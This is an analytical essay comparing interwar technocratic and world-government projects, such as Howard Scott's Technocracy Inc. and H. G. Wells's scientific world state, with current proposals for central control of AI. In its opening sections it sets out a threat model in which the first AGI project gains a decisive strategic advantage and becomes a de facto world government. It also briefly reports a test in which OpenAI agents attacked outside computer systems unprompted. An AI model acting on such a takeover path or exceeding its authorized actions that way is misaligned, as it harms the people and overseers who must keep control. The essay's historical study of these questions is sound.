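# What interwar technocratic world-order projects teach about centralized AI governance proposals

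## Central control of AI and the world of 1919–1939

Proposals for the central control of artificial intelligence (AI) would put the most advanced systems under one authority. This could be an international body with power over every developer, or a single state or alliance so far ahead of its rivals that it can set terms for everyone else. Supporters of both versions expect AI to give whoever controls it enormous economic and military power, perhaps within a few years, and they doubt that competing companies and governments will handle it safely. Between 1919 and 1950 engineers, novelists, economists and physicists, many of them British or American, drew up similar schemes to hand industry, air power, atomic energy or the government of the world to a single expert body. One of these schemes became official American policy, and nearly all of them failed.

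The interwar schemes and current AI proposals share an outlook as well as a structure. The historian Zaidi, in *Technological Internationalism and World Order*, calls this outlook "technological internationalism". It is the belief, which spread from the 1920s onwards, that powerful modern machines made a new world organization necessary and, together with the experts who understood them, made it possible. The legal scholar Chesterman (2026), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, finds the same belief in current calls for international experts to govern AI.

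The argument reached the United Nations in September 2026, when Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring, in the opening week of the General Assembly, that people must keep control of AI (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). The United States and China did not support the declaration, and President Trump told the Assembly that international oversight of AI was a "globalist scheme" (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). The next day the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American AI companies, asked the Security Council for international cooperation and common standards for testing. In July, 29 countries had signed a treaty founding an intergovernmental AI body with its headquarters in Shanghai (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). Cooperation of this sort falls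 well short of central control, and the case for going further depends on what AI may become.

### From AGI to a singleton

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work people can do. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. Superintelligence could come soon after AGI, because AGI could do AI research. An intelligence explosion is the very rapid progress that would follow once AI systems do this research, with each generation helping to build a more capable one.

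Part of this has begun. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, points out in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models now write most of the code at the major AI companies, though four years earlier they could barely produce a coherent line. A few months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that progress had sped up drastically since about the summer of 2026, chiefly because AI was helping to build its successors. He also described a test in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems without being asked to.

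If an intelligence explosion went far enough, the first group to build AGI might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let it dominate the world. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note from Forethought, describes how this could happen. The first project to build AGI has to decide whose instructions the system will follow, and the obvious choice is the project's own governing board. The system then improves itself or its successors until only that project has superintelligence. The project might then automate almost the whole economy, build an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed and prevent rivals from developing their own superintelligence. This would make it a de facto world government, even though no treaty or vote had established it. Forethought calls this scenario speculative. The outcome depends on how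 fast the explosion goes, how long it lasts and how far the project can manage without outside suppliers, none of which is yet known.

Such a path ends in what the philosopher Bostrom calls a singleton (*What is a Singleton?*, 2005). This is a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. It could arise from a decisive strategic advantage or from an agreement among governments to create a common authority.

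### Two families of proposals

Some current proposals would centralize control of AI by agreement. They call for a single international authority with exclusive power to license, halt or carry out the most advanced AI development. Supporters argue that a race pushes every competitor to cut corners, and that only a body with authority over all of them can end it. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* moves in this direction by recommending a body that has the power to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary, and whose legitimacy extends beyond any one bloc.

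The other family of proposals would give one state or coalition a commanding lead. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months over China by tightening export controls on advanced chips and by stopping Chinese companies from copying the abilities of American models. Its main concern is repression, because dictators have always needed people to watch and arrest others, and powerful AI may remove that need. Anthropic adds that companies in a close race would feel pressure to skip safety measures, so a large lead would leave more time for caution. It also rejects the idea that the race has a finish line, so the lead it describes is not by itself a decisive strategic advantage, though it could become one if an intelligence explosion multiplied it.

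Forethought asks who should run the leading AI project, given that the project might end up governing the world. It tentatively suggests a coalition of democracies under an interim arrangement, in which the coalition would hold authority for a fixed period and promise to renegotiate or give up its powers afterwards.

The families differ in the source of the authority's power. An international authority cannot act without the consent of rival states, while a leading coalition needs only to stay ahead, and outsiders must then trust its promises. In practice, a plan can combine the two approaches. Amodei's plan starts by placing outside evaluators inside each leading AI company, then sets safety standards shared among companies in democratic countries, and finally tries to coordinate with authoritarian governments. According to the Institute for Progress, more than 1,300 employees of frontier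 AI companies called in July 2026 for the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. A country could pursue that kind of coordination while also trying to keep a lead, although its rivals might doubt its sincerity.

### Why central authority appealed between the wars

Bostrom suggests that a catastrophe can speed the creation of a world authority, and he notes that the League of Nations and the United Nations each grew directly out of a world war. The First World War killed some nine million soldiers and persuaded many people that sovereign states, left to themselves, would fight another war like it.

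The war also gave governments unexpected practice in running economies. In August 1914 Walther Rathenau, the head of a large electrical company, set up an office in Berlin that rationed raw materials among Germany's arms manufacturers. Britain's Ministry of Munitions, founded in 1915, eventually ran more than two hundred factories of its own. In Washington the War Industries Board decided which firms should get steel and copper first. Its chairman from March 1918 was the financier Bernard Baruch, who presented the American plan for atomic energy to the United Nations in 1946. The Allies also pooled merchant ships, and in the last year of the war a joint council divided the cargo space among the member countries. Governments dismantled most of these arrangements soon after the armistice, but engineers and officials remembered that they had worked. Wartime conditions had helped, because people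 agreed on the goal, the state bought whatever the factories made, and the public accepted orders it would have resented in peacetime.

That memory gained force in the Depression. American industrial output fell by nearly half between 1929 and 1932, and by 1933 about a quarter of American workers had no job. Intact factories and mines stood idle while people went without the goods they could have made. Many engineers thought the cause was bad management of good equipment, and the remedy better managers, where an economist might have looked to banking or the gold standard. The Soviet Union, which had begun its first five-year plan in 1928, reported soaring industrial production in the same years. Foreign admirers paid much more attention to those reports than to the famine that killed millions of Soviet people in 1932 and 1933.

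Fear of bombing led some citizens to support drastic schemes for controlling aviation. In *The Bomber Will Always Get Through*, a speech to the House of Commons during a disarmament debate on 10 November, Baldwin (1932) warned that "no power on earth" could protect the man in the street from bombing. Stanley Baldwin was a former prime minister and a senior member of the government, so his audience had reason to think he knew. If there was no defence against bombers, safety had to come from controlling aircraft. Hansard's *Air Defence* records a member asking Baldwin in March 1936, when he was prime minister again, whether better defences had falsified his statement. He replied that there had been valuable progress and that the public interest forbade him to describe it. A year earlier, British researchers had shown that radio waves could detect an approaching aircraft. Supporters of drastic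 controls were therefore relying on a view of the bomber that secret research had begun to make outdated.

The League of Nations was founded in 1920 to keep the peace. Its members accepted "obligations not to resort to war", and Article 16 of its founding treaty, the Covenant, required them to cut off trade, finance and personal contact with a state that went to war in breach of those obligations. The League had no means of its own to enforce these terms. Its Council could recommend what armed forces members should contribute, but the members had to supply them, and the Council's decisions generally needed unanimity. *Economic Sanctions and International Security* explains that economic pressure also relied on the member states to help one another carry it out.

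The United States never joined the League of Nations. Japan seized Manchuria in 1931, rejected the League's findings, announced its withdrawal in 1933 and kept the territory. When Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, the members imposed sanctions but left out oil, which Mussolini's army could not do without. Italy completed its conquest in May 1936, and the members dropped the sanctions in July.

An observer in 1936 could conclude that the League had failed because it lacked force of its own and should be given some, or that it lacked force because the great powers would never let it have any and would reject a bolder design too. Most of the people who drew up schemes for stronger authority took the first view. They could point to specialized international bodies that seemed to do useful work, such as the International Labour Office, which dealt with conditions of employment. Zaidi describes the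 resulting hope that if experts could handle labour problems across borders, a board of aviation experts, or later of atomic experts, could handle security. The analogy's weak point is that a government that disliked a labour standard could usually ignore it at little risk to anyone, whereas a government that gave up its bombers would depend on the board for its survival.

### What the projects wanted to centralize

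Different projects of these decades focused on industry, armed force, one dangerous technology, or law, and each of these calls for a different kind of power.

Technocracy and central planning were both ways to run industry. Technocracy meant rule by technical experts in place of elected politicians and business owners, while central planning meant directing an economy's production by one plan instead of by market prices. An authority over industry has to decide what millions of people will make and use, so its success depends on whether its information is good enough.

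Other projects would have centralized armed force, usually in an international air force that could bomb an aggressor into submission. Zaidi stresses how warlike these plans for peace were. Their supporters described the bombing as police work, and after August 1945 some wanted to arm the air police with atomic bombs. Such an authority would have to be stronger than any state it might fight, so it is unclear who could restrain it.

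In the 1930s and 1940s, "international control" meant placing a dangerous technology under an international body that would regulate, own or operate it. Internationalists applied the idea to aviation and then to atomic energy. They valued what both technologies could do and wanted to manage them rather than ban them, so the international body would have had to distinguish peaceful uses from secret military ones. A more modest arrangement is the functional agency, an international body with authority over one technical task, such as civil aviation, but no general power to govern.

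World federation aimed to establish world law through a government with limited powers over states and individuals. Member states would keep their domestic self-government. Federalists wanted courts that could try a person for breaking world law, whereas the League could only condemn or punish a whole country. Such a federation requires people to accept a distant legislature as their own.

Many schemes combined several of these aims. AGI would make the aims harder to separate, since the same systems could run factories, design weapons and do scientific research. A body with exclusive control of AGI might gain power over both industry and armed force, even if its founders meant only to contain a dangerous technology.

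### Three ways to fail

Calling a project a failure can mean that governments never adopted it, that they adopted it and it did not work, or that it worked and the people in charge abused it.

The American plan for atomic energy is one of the projects that governments never adopted. It went before the United Nations in 1946, but the members could not agree on it. Their refusal is good evidence of which states expected to lose and what they would not give up, but very little evidence of how the proposed authority would have performed. Supporters of central control can fairly say that the plan was never tried, though critics can reply that a plan has a design defect if its most important parties will not sign it, however well it might have worked.

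David Lilienthal, who had helped to shape American atomic policy in the 1940s, later came to a harsher judgement. In lectures at Princeton in 1963, which Zaidi quotes, he said that he and his colleagues had been "obsessed with the idea of a Single Solution" because the bomb's power obsessed them. They had treated military, diplomatic and human problems as one problem, the atom, and looked for one answer to it. Zaidi thinks Lilienthal made the proposals sound more uniform than they were, since they varied with the politics and personal aims of the people who made them. Lilienthal's criticism of the reasoning still holds, and it applies to anyone who infers the size of the institution needed directly from the size of the danger.

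The League is the clearest case of a project that governments adopted but that did not work. Such a project leaves a record of decisions, which researchers can examine for lessons about powers, voting rules and incentives. The line between rejecting an institution and seeing it fail can blur when governments accept its text but withhold the means to carry it out. Article 43 of the United Nations Charter committed members to negotiate agreements placing national forces at the Security Council's call. Members ratified the Charter but, as Chesterman notes, have never concluded any such agreement.

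Abuse is the hardest failure to study, because few world-order projects ever held enough power to abuse. Authoritarian drift is the movement of a project, its leaders or its institutions towards unaccountable or coercive rule, and it can begin in a movement that never governs anybody. Empires provide examples of abuse by institutions that did hold power. From 1922 the Royal Air Force had charge of security in Iraq, then under British control, and it bombed villages whose people resisted the government or refused to pay taxes. The British government was satisfied because controlling the country with aircraft cost much less than keeping a large garrison there. The villagers had no say. According to Zaidi, internationalists hoped to apply such colonial lessons to policing Europe. Iraqi villagers could at least hope that the empire would one day withdraw or lose to a rival, but Bostrom warns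 that a bad singleton would have no rivals left.

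## The technocracy movement, 1919–1947

The technocracy movement campaigned to put engineers and scientists in charge of North America's industry and government. It grew out of a small circle in New York after the First World War, became a national craze in the winter of 1932–33, and survived into the 1940s as an organization with uniforms and a salute. It never governed anywhere, but its leaders wrote a constitution detailed enough to show how much power they wanted to concentrate and who could have checked it.

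### Veblen's engineers

The economist Thorstein Veblen supplied much of the movement's argument. In *The Engineers and the Price System* (1921), he contrasted the engineers who ran the mines, railways and factories with the "absentee owners" above them, who took no part in the work and whose managers held production down to whatever level kept prices profitable. Veblen imagined a "Soviet of technicians" taking over from the owners. A small executive council of engineers, with spokesmen for transport and distribution and with economists as advisers, would allocate power, materials and labour among the industries. He wanted to bar anyone with big-business experience from responsible posts because he thought such people could see production only in terms of profit and loss.

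Veblen also argued that if enough engineers stopped work together, industry would halt within weeks and they could demand an end to absentee ownership. But the public would have to tolerate the change, and skilled workers in transport and the main industries would have to support it actively. Otherwise the strike would bring only "a transient period of hardship and dissension". He thought both conditions were far off, with "no fear, and no hope" of a revolution soon, because Americans trusted businessmen and regarded technicians as "over-specialized cranks".

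In 1920 some of the people around Veblen formed the Technical Alliance to study waste in industry, with Howard Scott as chief engineer. Adair's *The Technocrats 1919-1967* (1970) shows that doubts about Scott began early. The Alliance's prospectus listed members whom nobody had consulted, including Veblen, who complained. Guido Marx, a lecturer whom Veblen had invited from California, met Scott and did not believe he was a trained technician. In 1921 a committee asked Scott to hand over the accounts. He declined, and the Alliance broke up. Scott spent the next decade in Greenwich Village, arguing that industry should measure production in units of energy.

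W. H. Smyth, a Californian engineer, coined the word "technocracy" in 1919 for a kind of industrial democracy in which experts would carry out the will of the people. Scott adopted the word and kept the central role for experts, but dropped the idea that they should carry out the popular will.

### The winter of 1932–33

The Depression gave Scott a much larger audience. In 1932 he and Walter Rautenstrauch, the head of industrial engineering at Columbia University, formed the Committee on Technocracy. Their Energy Survey was to chart a century of American production, employment and energy use, and an architects' relief committee provided unemployed draftsmen to draw the charts. By August 1932 they had finished about 150 of a planned 3,000 charts, but Scott was already predicting the collapse of the economic system.

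His diagnosis began with what he called the "price system", in which most people sold their labour for the money they needed to buy goods. Machines driven by coal, oil and water power now produced more goods with fewer hours of work. Each improvement put more goods on the market and took away the wages that would have bought them. Unsold goods forced factories to close, which cut wages again. New industries had once absorbed displaced workers, but the technocrats believed machines were now destroying jobs faster than industry could create them. They therefore thought no reform could succeed while incomes depended on hours of work, whether capitalists or a socialist state owned the factories.

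The theory offered an explanation for idle factories in a hungry country without blaming any large group of voters. Technocracy promised the unemployed abundance and a working week of about sixteen hours. It had charts, the backing of a famous university and a reputation for having predicted the Depression. There was also a gap in national leadership, because Herbert Hoover had lost the presidential election in November and Franklin Roosevelt did not take office until 4 March. Lepore (2025), in *The Failed Ideas That Drive Elon Musk*, counts more than 100 stories about technocracy in *The New York Times* in those four months. One West Coast publisher reported selling 10,000 copies of a pamphlet in two days and another 40,000 in two weeks.

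Some of Scott's evidence was poor. The American socialist Hal Draper, writing as Paul Temple, examined it in a hostile essay (Temple (1944), in *Technocracy*). Scott had described a machine that could lay eight miles of road a day with only two workers, but he left out the about thirty-five trucks that fed it and the many labourers who built its feeder lanes.

The diagnosis also fits the Depression badly. If machines had simply replaced workers, output should have held up while employment fell, but the two collapsed together. If, as the technocrats could reply, lost wages had closed the factories, then the immediate problem was a shortage of spending, which a government could relieve without abolishing money. During the Second World War, American factories had work for almost everyone who wanted it, even though their machines were better than in 1929. None of this disproves the claim that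 machines might one day do most human work, which Temple himself allowed was possible.

### Collapse and split

Reporters began to ask who Scott was. American Heritage's *Howard Scott and His Technocratic Utopia* describes him as having little formal education and says his most notable engineering job had been on a wartime nitrates project at Muscle Shoals, Alabama. Government investigators later accused him of "gross waste, inefficiency, and shoddy workmanship" on the project.

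On 13 January 1933 Scott spoke at the Hotel Pierre in New York to about 400 bankers, industrialists, economists and artists, and to a national radio audience. He groped for words and left sentences unfinished, and later claimed that someone had drugged him. People who wanted to know how engineers would come to govern were told, "Technocracy has no theory of the assumption of power."

Press opinion had been divided before the speech. The sociologist Henry Elsner, whose count Adair reprints, found six articles for technocracy and eight against it in *The New York Times* in the week of 8–14 January, then eight for and twenty-one against over the next two weeks. Columbia's president denied any academic connection with the group on 18 January, and within another week Rautenstrauch and three colleagues had resigned, saying they disagreed with some of Scott's statements. The American Engineering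 Council, an influential professional body, dismissed technocracy as a pseudo-scientific hoax. Its dismissal did more damage than the jokes in the newspapers because the technocrats' proposed government depended on engineers being willing to serve in it.

The remaining supporters disagreed about democracy. The writer Harold Loeb and his allies in the Continental Committee on Technocracy wanted an elected government to give the job of producing abundance to one of its departments. Scott's own organization, Technocracy Inc., expected the price system to collapse and wanted trained people ready to take over. At one meeting somebody asked Scott whether the movement would be democratic. Eleanor Steele, whom he later married, answered that of course it would, "but Howard should always have the power of veto", and Scott said nothing. The story comes from Charles Bonner, who sided with Loeb's committee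 and may have embellished it.

The two groups met at a convention in Chicago in June 1933. *Time* quoted Scott as saying there that bayonets would "line up" people who refused to join, but he denied ever advocating force. Loeb thought the convention divided the members, with believers in a picked elite joining Scott and almost everyone else joining the committee. Columbia's academics had already left, so by the time Technocracy Inc. published its plan of government in 1934, it had lost most of the people likely to argue with its leader.

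### A continent run like a telephone company

That plan appears in *The Design*, Lesson 21 of the *Technocracy Study Course*, which Scott produced with the geophysicist M. King Hubbert. Its model was the Bell Telephone system, where people who knew the work appointed the roughly 300,000 employees who built and ran the network. Hubbert and Scott wanted to organize all of North America the same way.

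The basic unit was the "functional sequence", an entire industry or public service such as transport, steel, agriculture, education or health. There would be 50 to 100 of these. A few other sequences would handle research, foreign relations, the armed forces, the coordination of each region, and "social relations", which meant courts without juries or opposing lawyers. One continental police force would replace all the local ones and could transfer any officer anywhere at short notice to prevent ties with local racketeers. Divisions based on latitude and longitude would replace states and provinces, with New York City in division 7340.

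The heads of the sequences would form the Continental Control, a body of about 100 members that would both make decisions and carry them out. It would choose one of its members as Continental Director. He would serve until retirement unless two thirds of the Control voted to remove him on formal charges. The Control could also veto his decisions on general policy by a two-thirds vote.

With 100 directors, two thirds means at least 67 votes. If 34 directors stay loyal to the Continental Director, only 66 can vote against him, so he keeps his post and his policy stands. In a Control of 55 members, he would need 19 allies. The plan does not make clear whether he keeps his own vote as a member, but if he does, he needs one fewer ally.

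The United States also requires two-thirds votes, in the Senate to convict an impeached president and in both houses of Congress to override a veto. But American voters can replace the president after four years, and they also choose the senators. In the technocratic plan, the Control itself appoints the directors of the sequences. The officers just below a vacant post nominate the candidates, which gives each industry some say, but those officers were themselves appointed from above. The plan sets no special majority for appointments. If a simple majority is enough, a faction of 51 could fill each vacancy with the most sympathetic nominee until it held nearly all the seats, and nobody outside the hierarchy could stop it.

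Hubbert and Scott thought technical work would discipline the people in charge. A man who could not do his job would soon be found out, and a circuit that broke the laws of electricity would fail even if the chief engineer had ordered it. This is a good argument for many engineering decisions. But the telephone engineers had a single test of success, whether the telephones worked. The Continental Control would have to decide how to divide the continent's energy among new hospitals, roads and private consumption. Experiments can inform such choices but cannot settle whose needs come first. Bell also had to answer to courts, regulators and elected legislatures, all of which the plan would have abolished.

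American Heritage asks why engineers with supreme power would be any less selfish than other people. Hubbert and Scott's plan offered a partial answer, since everyone would receive the same income and nobody could save it, give it away or use it as a bribe. This would remove the usual financial temptations of office but do nothing about the wish to keep power.

### Energy certificates

People would receive their income as energy certificates. The Control would first estimate how much energy the continent could use over two years. After setting aside enough for new construction, schools, hospitals and other shared needs, it would divide the rest equally among all adults. Hubbert and Scott gave 100,000 kilocalories a day as an illustration, about forty times the energy in a person's food. Each product would cost the energy used to make and deliver it. Driving a Ford for fifteen miles, for example,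 would cost roughly the energy in a gallon of gasoline.

The certificates would expire after two years, and only the person named on them could use them. Hubbert and Scott disliked money because people could save it, and if they saved too much, goods went unsold and factories shut. People would have no reason to save certificates that expired, and no need to, since their income would continue until death. Most would work only from age 25 to 45.

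Without market prices, planners would use a record of every purchase to find out what to produce. Each certificate would show its owner's sex, region, job and whether they had started work or retired. A shop would punch it with the catalogue number and energy cost of the goods and send it on for central processing. Headquarters could follow consumption day by day, by product, region, occupation, age and sex. Hubbert and Scott compared this to the instrument panel of a power station. They also required a "specific registration of the consumption of each individual", along with a description of the person.

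The technocrats wanted these records so they could match production to demand, and they never proposed using them against dissenters. But the same hierarchy would employ everyone, command the police and issue the certificates. *The Design* contains no rule about who could look at a person's file or for what purpose, so officials could easily have learned where a critic lived, worked and shopped.

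Pricing goods by energy also ignored scarcity. Temple pointed out that a dress sewn by hand might take less energy to make than a factory dress, and so would cost fewer certificates even if few seamstresses were available. A price in money would rise until fewer people wanted the dress, but its energy cost would stay the same, so officials would have to ration such goods in some other way. Economists were already arguing about whether planners could replace prices.

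### Grey suits and a Canadian ban

Membership figures for the movement are unreliable. The Continental Committee claimed 250,000 members in May 1933, which Adair calls "clearly inflated". Lepore and American Heritage both give about a quarter of a million without citing a source. Adair thinks membership peaked between 1938 and 1940, years after the newspapers had lost interest.

By then Technocracy Inc. was strongest on the Pacific coast and in western Canada. Its members wore grey suits, drove grey cars and saluted. Some used numbers instead of names. For many it was also a social club, and the Vancouver branches had their own orchestra. In 1942, according to Temple, the organization could afford $100,000 for a series of newspaper advertisements.

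Canada banned Technocracy Inc. in June 1940, along with the Communist Party, the Jehovah's Witnesses and other groups. Prime Minister Mackenzie King told the House of Commons that one of the organization's aims was to overthrow the government by force. Argyle (2018), in *The Last Utopians*, reports that the authorities produced no evidence that it had advocated violence, and they lifted the ban without explanation in October 1943. Scott believed he had provoked the ban by calling for "total conscription", under which the state would have conscripted wealth and industry as well as soldiers.

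Joshua Haldeman, a chiropractor, leading technocrat and grandfather of Elon Musk, was one of the Canadians prosecuted under the ban. Lepore writes that a court convicted him, but Argyle writes that it acquitted him. Lepore sees Haldeman's ideas in Musk's efforts to shrink the American government in 2025, but she argues mainly from the similarity between them, and Haldeman died when Musk was two.

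The movement's last big public event was Operation Columbia. On 1 July 1947 a motorcade of about 600 cars, which had set out from Los Angeles, crossed into British Columbia. Five thousand people paid a dollar each to hear Scott speak in Vancouver. A local reporter described his voice as "bored" and "sleepy". The motorcade did not revive the movement, although Technocracy Inc. carried on as a small organization for decades.

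### Why the movement failed

Lepore thinks technocracy failed chiefly because democracy succeeded. In her account, Roosevelt's New Deal gave people relief and jobs within months, so they no longer needed to risk a new form of government. But *The New York Times* reported that the "cult" was on the wane on 29 January 1933, five weeks before Roosevelt took office. The New Deal did not end the craze, though it may well have prevented another one. If Adair is right about membership, Technocracy Inc. grew during the New Deal.

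*Technocracy and the American dream* (Akin, 1977) attributes the movement's rapid decline to its failure to develop a political philosophy that could reconcile an aristocracy of technicians with democracy. The failure was also practical, as Scott had admitted at the Hotel Pierre. He could hardly campaign for votes because he promised to abolish voting, and he denied wanting to use force. H. G. Wells, who also hoped to see technicians rule, at least imagined how they might seize control. Veblen had proposed a strike with the support of organized labour, but Scott's followers dismissed the labour movement because they thought machines would soon make it irrelevant. A few years later, American unions organized the mass-production industries, partly through sit-down strikes.

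Adair suggests that the technocrats' view of history made them passive. He compares them to religious movements whose members expect the end of the world and prepare for it, but see no need to bring it about. The technocrats announced in a 1938 pamphlet that the price system could not last much beyond 1943, but American industry was running at full capacity that year.

It is still disputed whether the movement was fascist or becoming so. Temple had no doubt, citing the uniforms, the salute, the mysterious funds and the cult of Scott as a "Man of Destiny", and he argued that its talk of shared wealth hid contempt for workers. But he was a socialist attacking a rival for the loyalty of the unemployed. The programme differed from fascism in important ways. It offered men and women equal incomes, abolished private profit and had no cult of war or racial doctrine at its centre. "Authoritarian"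 fits it better, because Hubbert and Scott wrote that they had examined the ideas of democracy and human equality and found nothing in them of use to their design, and they gave North Americans no lawful way to remove their rulers.

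## H. G. Wells and the scientific world state, 1928–1944

The English novelist H. G. Wells, famous since the 1890s for *The Time Machine* and *The War of the Worlds*, spent much of his later life trying to explain how engineers would come to power, a question Howard Scott could not answer. Wells wanted one scientific government for the whole world. In 1928 he described a movement that could build it, and in 1933 he published an imaginary history in which technicians seize the planet's transport, rule for decades as dictators and then, least plausibly, retire.

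### The case for a single control

Wells wrote about air war before any country had a bomber force. Airminded, a website on the history of air power, notes that he thought aircraft could wreck civilization but could also be the basis of a technocratic world state. He developed both ideas in novels from 1908 onwards.

In his nonfiction book *The Open Conspiracy*, Wells (1928) argued that machines had enlarged the scale on which people could trade, travel and kill, but governments had not grown to match. As long as states remained sovereign, each would keep weapons because its neighbours did, and each improvement in weapons would make the next war worse. Promises to disarm would not help much, since a frightened government had good reason to break them. War would therefore continue until "some common political control dominates the earth". Besides controlling armed forces, the world authority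 would have to manage the production and movement of staple goods and the growth and migration of peoples, because states also came into conflict over raw materials, trade and growing populations. Humanity could then put the energy it was wasting on war and the scramble for a living into research and creative work.

The first half of this argument is strong, and the League's failures over Manchuria and Ethiopia soon strengthened it. The step from controlling weapons to controlling goods and population is weaker. Countries can quarrel over tariffs for generations without fighting, and an authority over food, work and family size has far more power to abuse than one that controls only bombers.

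### A conspiracy in daylight

The movement would begin with small groups of students, townspeople, bankers, industrialists and scientists, meeting weekly to study and argue. They would press schools to teach world history, and they would declare, before any war began, that they would not fight for their national governments. They would form special associations, open to outsiders, for practical jobs such as funding laboratories or indexing scientific papers. These associations would grow into worldwide organizations for research, finance and industry, and gradually do more of the work of government. Wells expected the movement to "become itself a world direction". Its members would regard existing governments as provisional and aim to put at least credit, transport and staple production under a world directorate.

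In Wells's plan, this minority would not be elected. He dismissed a parliament of mankind as inconceivable in a world of so many languages, and he left open whether voters would choose the new governing bodies. He also rejected the Marxist hope that the poor would build the new order, because he expected little from them beyond resentment. The competent people he wanted were found in every class, and many already ran banks and factories.

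A central bureau would survey the world's resources, estimate its needs and apportion production. Like the technocrats' Continental Control, it would have to choose between competing needs. Wells compared its guidance to a map, which people obey although it "imposes no will on anyone", but travellers with a map choose their own destination. He also pointed to the international postal system, which carried a letter from Chile to Norway without any sovereign in charge. The post, like Bell's telephones, could be judged by a single test of success, but the bureau could not.

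Wells knew that his directors might become tyrants. A world Caesar, he wrote, would be hardly better than chaos, and human beings are "never quite trustworthy in the dark". He therefore wanted the conspiracy to be open, accepting delay and tactical disadvantage so that critics could watch every step. He thought it would be lost if it went underground. He wanted criticism to be powerful enough to replace bad directors, but he described no procedure for doing this.

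Bertrand Russell told Wells that he knew of nothing he agreed with more entirely, although Project Gutenberg's introduction to the book adds that Russell was asking for money at the time.

### How the technicians take over

*The Shape of Things to Come* (1933) takes the form of a history textbook from 2106, which a League of Nations official named Philip Raven reads in his dreams. Wells blames the collapse of the old order on uneven industrial growth, unsound money and political systems that could not adapt. War lasts from 1940 to 1950, famine and epidemics follow, and most national governments survive only in name.

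The surviving pilots and shipping operators form a Transport Union, which in 1965 holds a conference of scientists and technicians at Basra in Iraq. They take over the world's aerodromes without paying for them. Owners must register every aeroplane and pay a fee, or the new air police will treat it as a pirate. The police have about 3,000 aeroplanes and 25,000 people, which would have been a small force before the war but is now the strongest in the world. When a Soviet commissar objects that Moscow will never allow this, a Russian aircraft builder points out that the commissar came to Basra in the builder's squadron and depends on it to get home.

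Wells used that exchange to present his theory that governments' power depends on people who can withdraw their skills. The new Air and Sea Control uses the same advantage on a larger scale. By 1970 its three main branches employ about two million people and pay them in a currency based on energy, like the technocrats' certificates. All its property belongs to the Modern State Society, a body of about a quarter of a million technically qualified Fellows. The Fellows can vote on the Society's affairs, but its employees and customers cannot. By 1975 the Control has a monopoly of air and sea transport, which in practice gives it control of the world's trade in staple goods.

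Governments and businesses then revive and demand their property back. At a second Basra conference, in 1978, the Fellows consider whether to negotiate with these claimants, bribe them or rule them. A botanist named Tagore argues that the Society has no right to compel anyone, and the social psychologists attack his speech. Arden Essenden, whom the textbook calls a "fanatic of action", persuades the majority that they would be traitors if they held power and failed to use it. The conference enlarges the police to a million men and announces that its World Council is "the only sovereign upon this planet".

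By then the technicians have abandoned the method of *The Open Conspiracy*. They disguised the first conference as a meeting on "Scientific and Mercantile Communications" and held the second behind closed doors. Wells had warned in 1928 that unity won this way would scarcely be worth having. The plot also depends on a catastrophe that has already destroyed every great power. The textbook mentions a real French plan for an international air force and calls it hopelessly impractical in a world of sovereign states.

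### The Air Dictatorship

In Wells's story, the first serious clash comes when Fascists from Rome seize some aircraft, which the Pope blesses at Ostia. A young police commander has orders to use sleeping gas only against armed resistance, but he hates the Church and gasses the whole ceremony. A falling gas container kills a priest.

The Council goes further instead of apologizing. Ten days later its guards close the chief holy places in Mecca. It shuts kosher slaughterhouses throughout the world, and an Act of Uniformity permits only the Council's own faith. Its members had already claimed control of education, but they realize only now that they mean to govern belief as well.

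Nationalist rebels cannot fight a war without transport, so they turn to assassination and commit more than 120,000 political murders. The government answers with spies, searches and agents provocateurs. Over 29 years it carries out 47,066 political executions, more than seven per cent of them (about 3,300) on anonymous, circumstantial or otherwise poor evidence. Condemned prisoners receive a poison tablet and may take it among friends in a beautiful place. Rin Kay, a psychologist who helped found the regime, protests that people are not good enough to hold this power over one another. Essenden, who had drafted the proclamation of world government, is among the first to die. His colleagues condemn him in private because an open trial might start a revolt.

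Younger people from the movement's schools gradually replace the founders by outworking them, without a vote or a coup. Their regime, the Air Dictatorship, lasts nearly forty years, and some of the textbook's historians call it the Puritan Tyranny. It withdraws old novels and plays from circulation, jails people for "hate incitement", exiles or fines religious teachers, and fines parents who obstruct their children's schooling. Its leaders think it improper to record who chaired the Council or proposed a motion, so later historians struggle to learn their names. They also rebuild or disinfect every house in the world and wipe out cholera, typhus and measles. According to Wells's imagined textbook, the good was "beyond all measure greater than the evil".

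The textbook, however, is a product of the system it judges. Wells adds a fictional editor who detects a "flavour" of "inhumanity" in its account and suspects that he would have been one of the rebels. The editor's unease makes the novel more than propaganda for dictatorship, though Wells gives most of the arguments to the textbook.

### Why the rulers step down

By 2045 the average councillor is 61, and the Council is inventing work because it fears what people might do with leisure. Its own schools bring it down. The founders had given General Psychology, a research department, great influence over education and law, and the department studies the Council's orders too. Officials begin sending back instructions as unsuited to the psychology of the workers concerned. When the Council insists on obedience, the educators reply with a paper on "the social harmfulness of unquestioning obedience".

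The final dispute is over a trivial matter, a thirty-year-old ban on naked athletics that the educators set aside. In 2059 the Council tries to assert its authority at a conference at Mégève in the French Alps. Emil Donadieu, an education official, tells the councillors that war and poverty are over and that a supreme government has nothing left to do. The youngest councillor, Eric Gunnarsson, begins to object, "Yes, but—", and the textbook never mentions him again. Wells ends the chapter with a declaration that thanks the Council and dissolves the world government, leaving specialized Controls for transport, food, education and other functions to deal with one another directly.

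Part of this is plausible. Rulers depend on subordinates to carry out their orders, and by 2059 the Controls have been ignoring the Council for more than a decade. A technical state also needs educated people, and people trained to find faults in machines may start looking for faults in policies.

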